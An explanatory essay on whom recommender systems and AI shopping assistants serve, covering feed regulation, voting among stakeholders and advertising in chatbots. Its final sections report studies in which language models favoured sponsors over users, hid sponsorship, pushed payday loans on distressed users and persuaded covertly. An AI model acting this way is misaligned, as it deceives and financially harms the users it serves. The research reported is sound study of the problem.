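In September 2026 the Australian government was consulting on a stronger right to refuse algorithmic ranking, under a law that could let people return to a chronological feed of the accounts they follow. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told Australian journalists that the app would be much less interesting without ranking, and that creators who rely on it to find an audience would suffer. *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* (Constantin, 2026) reports his claim that engagement can fall by half on a chronological feed and that satisfaction drops sharply.

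Meta has an obvious commercial interest in this argument, as *Instagram Chief warns against eliminating algorithms* (Hutchinson, 2026) implies, but parts of it are sound. Moehring and colleagues, who want to change how platforms rank posts, also find that chronological feeds reduce use and that people tend to switch back to algorithmic feeds if they can. Chronological feeds can contain more abuse, politics and untrustworthy material, and less from people's own social networks. They also reward frequent posting, which let news outlets dominate the chronological feeds in Milli and colleagues' study.

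Mosseri is probably right about creators too. A feed limited to followed accounts doesn't show users anyone new, so established creators would keep their followers while newcomers lost their main way of being found. Giving users this choice could therefore set their interests against those of small creators.

The claim about satisfaction is harder to accept. A fall in engagement doesn't show that users are worse off, since people may stop when they have seen enough. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter users wanted to see the ranked tweets barely more than the newest ones. Instagram may differ, because its users follow fewer news outlets or care less about seeing posts immediately. But if a rule only requires platforms to offer a chronological feed, anyone who prefers the ranked one can keep it, so some people's dislike of chronological feeds is a weak reason to deny them to everyone else.

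### The Better Feeds proposal

In the United States, legislators in 35 states introduced more than 75 bills on social media algorithms in 2023 and 2024, many of which would restrict personalisation or promote chronological feeds. Moehring and colleagues argue that legislators do not have to choose between feeds ranked by short-term engagement and feeds without personalisation, because a platform can personalise a feed using a better measure than short-term engagement.

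One proposal is for every platform to offer at least one feed designed for "long-term user value", meaning what people want when they think ahead. A platform could estimate this from users' settings, from surveys, or from a model that predicts the survey answers. For people who have expressed no other preference, the accounts they follow could serve as a rough guide. Widespread regret or loss of self-control among users would be a sign that the platform had misjudged what they value.

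Because so few people change their settings, the proposal also covers defaults. Children would by default get the feed designed for long-term value, or a non-personalised one if the platform knew too little about what benefits them. Outside the United States, the group would extend the long-term default to adults, because free-speech law is less of an obstacle there.

Platforms would also have to keep some users on an old design for at least 12 months and publish how they fared compared with everyone else. Suppose a new ranking increases use by 2% in its first month but drives 5% of users away by the tenth. The ranking would look successful in a two-week test, but the 12-month comparison would reveal the loss.

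Even a year-long test would miss how a new ranking changes what creators post, as the shorter experiments on X and Facebook did, because users on the old ranking would see those posts too.

Under the disclosure rules, platforms would publish which quarter of the range each weight falls into, from least to most important, instead of the exact number, partly to protect trade secrets. This would reveal that a reply counts for more than a like, but it could hide gradual changes such as those X made in late 2026.

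Each platform would still define long-term value for itself, so its owner would keep the most important decision. To make that power harder to abuse, Moehring and colleagues would require companies to publish the targets they set for the teams that build their recommenders. This would expose a company that promised long-term value but rewarded its engineers for increasing the time users spend on the platform. Because a company could publish one set of targets and give its staff another, they also recommend independent audits.

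## Whom a recommender should serve: the answers proposed

Published targets and independent audits can show whether a company keeps its promises to users, but not whom its recommender should serve. Researchers, engineers and lawyers have proposed four main answers: the owner, the user, everyone with a stake in the system, and society as a whole.

### The owner

In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray and colleagues describe alignment as making an AI system act on the values of its principal. If the principal is the owner, a feed that maximizes the owner's earnings is already aligned. People who dislike the result should then change what the owner gets paid for, not the software.

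Taiwan's law on scam ads is good evidence for this view, because the threat of fines was enough to make Meta verify advertisers there.

An engineer who works on Netflix's recommender made a related argument in reply to Vendrov and Nixon's essay *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*. Netflix earns money from subscriptions, so it gains by keeping subscribers and has no direct reason to maximise viewing. The engineer reasoned that if people pay for what they want, the company should do best by providing it.

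Spotify is a problem for this argument. Its subscribers pay too, yet it earns more when it plays them tracks that cost it less. A subscription only discourages a company from doing things that would make people cancel, and listeners who can't tell which songs have a paid boost won't cancel over them.

Competition between recommenders might help. *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) simulates a network of users who either cooperate with their neighbours or cheat them. A user with a cheating neighbour looks for a replacement, and the recommender suggests one. A recommender that suggests only cheats gets the most requests, because its users always have somebody to replace, while one that suggests only cooperators gets the fewest. If requests count as engagement, the recommender that suggests only cheats therefore scores highest. Recommenders trained to maximise engagement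 usually left the simulated society worse off than ones trained to spread cooperation. Competition generally improved the outcome, but the simulated users are simple programs that, unlike real users, have no friends or followers to lose by moving to another platform.

### The user, as an honest adviser would

Franck and Peitz use independent advice, from an adviser with no stake in what the user chooses, as a benchmark for recommendations. They list fifteen other objectives that can lead a platform away from this benchmark. The examples in the table come from cases described earlier.

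| What the platform is after | Objectives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value now | Commission on other firms' sales; sales of its own offers; extracting more from users; sponsored recommendations; room for ads; learning preferences | Spotify's Discovery Mode |
| Value later | Engagement and retention; shaping perceptions; steering demand for operational reasons; dependence on its ecosystem; staying the gateway | Facebook's points for comments |
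| Influence, welfare and integrity | Persuasion for third parties; ideological and social influence; welfare and the public interest; integrity and safety | YouTube's demotion of borderline videos |

The last row shows that a departure from the benchmark isn't always a fault. A platform that hides a video promoting a false cancer cure from someone who wants to watch it is no longer giving that person independent advice, but many people would approve.

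*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) takes a stricter view on the user's behalf. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, whom the law requires to act loyally for another person. The paper argues that a developer that profits from engagement and also controls how its system treats users has a conflict of interest, which breaches loyalty even if nobody is harmed. Optimising for signals that track users' benefit creates no such conflict. Fixing a bad output doesn't remove the conflict. When Facebook stopped counting angry reactions, for example, it improved the feed but made its next decision under the same commercial pressure. The proposed remedies include independent review of how developers train and test their systems, with a written justification whenever they put engagement ahead of users' interests.

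However, it can be hard to tell what loyalty requires. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray and colleagues consider a platform that can infer that someone has an eating disorder. They ask whether the platform may, or even must, refuse that person's requests for dieting videos if research shows that such videos harm people with eating disorders. Vendrov and Nixon would go by what users would want with more information and more time to think. This standard gives the platform a reason to refuse, but it also lets the platform overrule users based on a guess about what they would want.

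The Netflix engineer raised a practical version of this difficulty. People say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch crime shows. If Netflix ranked by what people said they wanted and more of them cancelled, would that mean they truly preferred not to subscribe? An honest adviser could answer yes, since the best advice is sometimes to close the app, but a company that depends on subscriptions has little reason to give that advice.

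### Everyone with a stake

Serving users alone would leave creators with no claim of their own. *Recommending With, Not For*, by Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, argues that users, creators and others affected should help design recommenders as equals. At present, a platform's staff usually come up with an idea, test it on past data, perhaps show it to a small group, and then try it on live users, who mostly react to what the staff have designed. The approach the paper proposes, participatory design, began with Scandinavian trade unions that wanted workers to have a say over technology in their workplaces.

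Stray and colleagues describe a working example from a volunteer food-delivery service. Drivers, donors, recipients and the charity's employees each helped build a model of their own preferences, and the models then voted on how to match deliveries. The vote used the Borda rule, which gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it. The system's designers reported that it distributed food better and that participants thought it fair. Forster and colleagues propose a similar system in *Fair Agents*, with a separate AI agent voting for each group.

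An invented example shows a well-known weakness of voting. Three parties rank three designs for a video feed: one shows familiar accounts, one helps people discover new creators, and one is full of shopping videos.

| Party | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Familiar | Discovery | Shopping |
| Creators | Discovery | Shopping | Familiar |
| Advertisers | Shopping | Familiar | Discovery |

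These rankings form a cycle like that of the football, cooking and travel videos in the creators' game. Familiar beats discovery by two votes to one, discovery beats shopping, and shopping beats familiar. Whichever design the platform adopts, two of the three parties would vote to replace it. Each party's ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only when the three rankings are combined.

If the platform holds two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining design, it can get any result it wants by choosing which two designs compete first. Shopping wins overall if the first vote is between familiar and discovery, and familiar wins if the first vote is between discovery and shopping.

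Giving the parties unequal votes may not remove the cycle. If users have 45 votes, creators 30 and advertisers 25, any two parties can still outvote the third, so the cycle remains. If users have 51, the cycle disappears, but only because users then decide every outcome alone.

The Borda rule avoids the cycle. With 2 points for a first choice and 1 for a second, and votes of 45, 30 and 25, familiar gets 115 points, discovery 105 and shopping 80. But the winner changes if someone adds a fourth design, a slightly worse version of discovery that every party ranks just below the original. The rankings are then worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and discovery beats familiar by 205 to 185. Adding an option that nobody prefers to discovery makes discovery win, so whoever draws up the list of options has a good deal of power.

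Ranked Pairs, another rule that Forster and colleagues mention, resists this trick. It accepts the largest majorities first and ignores any that would complete a cycle. Here it ignores the 55 votes for shopping over familiar, and familiar wins with or without the extra design.

A platform that adds up numerical scores with fixed weights can't cycle in this way either, but it has to decide how much a creator's gain counts relative to a user's. Voting avoids that decision by ignoring how strongly anyone feels. If users would hate the shopping feed and advertisers only mildly prefer it, the ballots don't show that difference.

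A good voting rule also doesn't settle who gets a vote. Some advertisers are fraudsters, and few people would want to give them a share of the decision. Ekstrand and colleagues point out that the word "stakeholder" hides differences in power. The food-delivery service had no shareholders or advertisers, and its managers wanted to share control, whereas a commercial owner would have to give up something valuable to do so. Forster and colleagues would at least measure how much each party influenced the final ranking, so that outsiders could see whether the consultation made a difference.

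### Society, including people who never use the platform

Recommenders can also affect people who don't use them. Stray and colleagues give the example of driving directions that route traffic through quiet neighbourhoods. Suppose an app saves 300 drivers a minute each by sending them down a side street, where 100 pedestrians then each wait four minutes longer to cross. Every user of the app gains, but the pedestrians lose 400 minutes in total, more than the 300 the drivers save.

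Feeds can affect people who don't use them. A voter who avoids social media still lives under the government that other people's feeds helped to elect. This is the main argument for having recommenders serve society as a whole, and the reasoning behind European rules that require large platforms to assess risks to the public.

One worry about asking recommenders to serve society is that somebody must decide what is good for society, and it may be the company. Vendrov and Nixon, who want better-aligned recommenders, warn that a system designed to reduce anger could also suppress justified anger, such as the reaction to failures in planning for Hurricane Katrina. A platform with that much influence over anger could also increase it.

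Stray and colleagues answer in part that any recommender needs an objective. A news feed that only avoids falsehoods still has to choose among thousands of true stories. The company therefore can't avoid favouring some outcomes, though it can give courts, legislatures or the public more say in which ones. The effects are still hard to measure, and Vendrov and Nixon later added a note to their essay conceding that the evidence for specific harms from recommenders was "quite weak and speculative".

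### The wrong goal or the wrong party

These disputes involve two very different problems, though people often describe them as one. A recommender may optimize for something other than what people want because it uses a poor measure of its owner's intended goal, or because it does exactly what its owner intended and this harms someone else.

In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) defines functional misalignment as a structural mismatch between what a system optimises and "what people want, need or value". Lerman emphasises that the systems "perform as designed" and attributes the mismatch to three mechanisms. First, quick, emotional reactions are easier to record and predict than considered judgements, so systems learn most from those reactions. Second, what people see affects what they do, and their behaviour becomes the next round of data.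 Third, across millions of people, these loops add up to effects that nobody chose, such as polarisation.

MusicLab, a music experiment that Lerman cites, shows that this can happen without a conflict of interest. Participants rated songs by unknown artists, listed by number of earlier downloads. A few songs came to dominate, but the winners differed widely between groups with identical set-ups, and a song's quality predicted its success poorly. Nobody earned more when a mediocre song won, but the ranking used popularity as a stand-in for quality and amplified early luck.

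One way to tell the two problems apart is to imagine that the owner knew exactly what every user wanted. The table applies this test to several cases.

| Case | Would the owner change the ranking? |
|---|---|
| MusicLab | Yes, because nobody benefited from the distortion |
| Kleinberg and colleagues' well-meaning platform | Yes, because it cares only about its users' welfare |
| Facebook's angry reaction | Yes, as it eventually did, at no measurable cost |
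| Spotify's Discovery Mode | Only in part, because Spotify already reduces the boost for songs people skip but earns more from the rest |
| Meta's suspected scam ads | Not by much, because staff already knew that users didn't want them |

Lerman's account explains the first two cases well and helps explain the third, but it explains the last two poorly. The definition covers them, since nobody wants to lose their savings, but the three mechanisms don't explain them. Meta's staff had estimated the amount of fraud, the income from it and the cost of stopping it, and managers set the limit on lost revenue.

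The two problems need different remedies. Lerman recommends asking people about their considered preferences and measuring their well-being alongside their clicks. These measures would help an owner who wants to serve users but can't tell how. They would change little if the owner profits from the mismatch, in which case a fine, a competitor or a legal duty is more likely to work. A single feed can have both problems, when the data on what holds people's attention are misleading and the owner has a reason not to look too hard for better data.

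### Better than what?

Vendrov and Nixon asked why recommenders weren't already aligned. The Netflix engineer replied that the question made little sense without a measure of alignment. The engineer wrote that people would surely prefer Netflix's or YouTube's recommendations to random titles, so the systems were already aligned "in that basic sense".

That is almost certainly true of the choice between one film and another, but we can infer less from it about a whole evening. Suppose someone has a free hour, divided into six ten-minute slots, and any other activity is worth 6 per slot to them.

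| What the app shows | What the person does | Value of the hour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no app) | Spends the hour on other things | 36 |
| Random videos, worth 2 each | Watches one and leaves | 32 |
| Videos worth 5 each, chosen to hold attention | Stays for all six | 30 |
| The two best videos, worth 8 each, and then a natural stopping point | Watches both and leaves | 40 |

Each video in the third row is two and a half times as good as a random one, but the person has a worse hour than with the random feed, because the random feed was easy to leave. Another commenter, who had tried to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they took up more time than intended, told the engineer much the same thing. The commenter suggested a different minimum standard, that a user should be better off with the recommender than without it.

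Each of these baselines helps test a different complaint. Comparing a recommender with random choice shows whether it can predict taste. Comparing it with having no recommender shows whether it benefits the user, and comparing it with the best available ranking shows how much the owner's other goals harm the user. Users rated Twitter's ranking only about as highly as another baseline, the chronological feed, which is a much less impressive result than beating random posts would be.

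Random choice can also be hard to beat. Carvalho found that a rule introducing cooperators to cooperators and cheats to cheats spread cooperation less than random introductions did, perhaps because the cheats no longer met cooperators to imitate.

### Assistants that recommend products

A chatbot that answers "which laptop should I buy?" is also a recommender, but it can seem much more like an adviser than a feed does, because it gives reasons and usually names only a few products. For *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) audited 1,536 responses to shopping questions. ChatGPT stated a personal preference ("I'd buy this one") in 79% of the answers that recommended products, compared with 7% for Google's Gemini and 2% for the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results.

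Google extended ads to AI Overviews on desktop computers in May 2025. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a test in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. Free users can turn the ads off, but they then get fewer messages a day. By the end of August the ads were earning revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), and the programme now covers 89 countries. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) puts ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week, so the ads earn less than a dollar a year per weekly user.

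The companies take different positions on advertising. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you", as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*. A separate system reads the conversation and chooses the ads, which appear below the answer. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), Google's ads can appear inside an AI Overview in some countries, and Google selects them through its existing auctions. Anthropic has ruled out ads in its assistant, explaining in *Claude is a space to think* that it wants Claude to act "unambiguously in our users' interests".

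OpenAI's separation of ads from answers resembles the usual arrangement on social media. It protects users from paid answers, but the company still has an interest in longer conversations and in conversations about things people can buy. Franck and Peitz list creating room for ads as a separate objective, and it could affect how a company trains its assistant even if no advertiser is involved. There is no evidence that OpenAI has trained its assistant this way.

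Outsiders would find it hard to check whether an assistant favors advertisers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that the assistants often recommended different products when asked the same question again. An auditor who saw ChatGPT recommend an advertiser's phone once would therefore learn very little. To detect a bias, the auditor would have to repeat the question many times, with and without the advertiser.

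### What models did when told to favour a sponsor

Many businesses build shopping or travel assistants on other companies' models and can write their own instructions into the system prompt, the text that a model receives before the user's message. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested what happens when those instructions conflict with the user's interests. They set up 23 models as flight-booking assistants and encouraged but did not require them to favour certain airlines. Each model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at roughly half the price.

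Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Newer models may behave differently. On average, models recommended the expensive flight 64% of the time to users who seemed well off and 49% of the time to users who seemed poor.

Wu and colleagues also estimated how much weight the models gave each side, using a formula much like a ranking score:

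value of a recommendation = β × user's benefit + γ × company's benefit

The user's benefit falls as the price rises relative to the user's wealth, and the company's benefit rises with its commission. Nobody had chosen the weights on these two benefits, as a platform's staff would, so the researchers inferred them from the models' answers. Most models responded to the user's benefit, but they responded less consistently to the size of the commission. Even so, when users could afford only the cheaper ticket, the models recommended the expensive one 21% of the time on average.

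The models didn't misrepresent prices, times or stopovers. In a second test, when users asked to book a particular flight, the models often brought up a sponsored alternative. In about 65% of those cases, they didn't make the sponsorship clear.

Telling a model to put the customer first didn't reliably work. Many models responded as intended, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when told to act only for the customer. With extended reasoning turned off, Claude 4.5 Opus moved sharply against the instruction, whichever side it was told to favour.

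Whether 83% is a bad score depends on whom the assistant works for. A booking site that sees itself as the principal would prefer Grok's behaviour to Claude's, but the traveller probably thinks the assistant works for them. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) makes the legal point that a shopping agent with hidden instructions to favour a seller works for the company that deployed it, and "not entirely for the user".

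Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the tests on ten openly available models and two older OpenAI ones. The ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0%, and for the two OpenAI models it fell from 53.0% to zero. The sponsored flight cost about $750 more on average, so a traveller who always took the advice would overpay by an average of about $350 per trip without the table and less than $10 with it.

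That defence is easy and effective for anyone who knows to use it. It works because the cheaper flight is clearly better when the prices are side by side. Maier and colleagues don't expect it to help in their most worrying test, in which a user in financial distress asked for help and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make small, very expensive loans. The two OpenAI models promoted such loans in all 200 trials, and the ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000. (The count came from a keyword search that included a few negative mentions.) In Wu and colleagues' original version of the test, GPT-5.1 promoted the loans 71% of the time.

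These percentages depend on how researchers run the test. Maier and colleagues first measured a sponsored rate of 4.7%, where they expected about 65%, because the grading model ran out of space before outputting a grade. The tests also put the sponsor in the system prompt, which OpenAI promises not to do with its own ads, so they are better evidence of what a business could do with these models than of what ChatGPT does now.

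Ordinary performance tests would probably not reveal that a model acts in the interest of someone other than its user. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) reports that telling a model to serve ads lowered its scores by only about 2% on some benchmarks.

### When people shop with a persuasive assistant

The tests on models alone don't show whether people follow the advice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book to keep, using either a search page or a chatbot. A fifth of the books, chosen at random, were "sponsored". The last column gives the share of the books people named as promoted that were in fact sponsored. People who noticed no promotion count as zero.

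| How the shop promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Accuracy in spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

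Putting sponsored books first made little difference, but active persuasion nearly tripled the rate. The labels and warning had no statistically significant effect on what people chose. All five models in the study, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, were similarly persuasive.

It is less clear that the readers lost anything. When Salvi and colleagues offered them a dollar in place of the book, between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. After learning which books the shop had promoted, about 5 percentage points fewer in the persuasion groups wanted to keep theirs. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) notes that a model's selection of a product is not direct evidence of how much a person benefits from it.

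The study's design also made serious losses unlikely. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they probably included good ones for most readers. Real sponsors aren't a random selection, and the firms with the most to gain from persuasion may be those whose products people wouldn't otherwise choose, such as payday lenders.

*ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) suggests using two agents. A general assistant with no interest in the sale would advise the buyer, and a separate agent, clearly labelled as the merchant's, would do the selling. OpenAI has begun testing something close to the selling agent. Its *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes "Sponsored Agents", which talk to people who have clicked on a business's ad. Labels did little to weaken a persuasive chatbot in Salvi and colleagues' experiment, so labelling the merchant's agent may not protect buyers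 much. However, buyers could ask the general assistant for a second opinion, which the readers in the experiment could not do.
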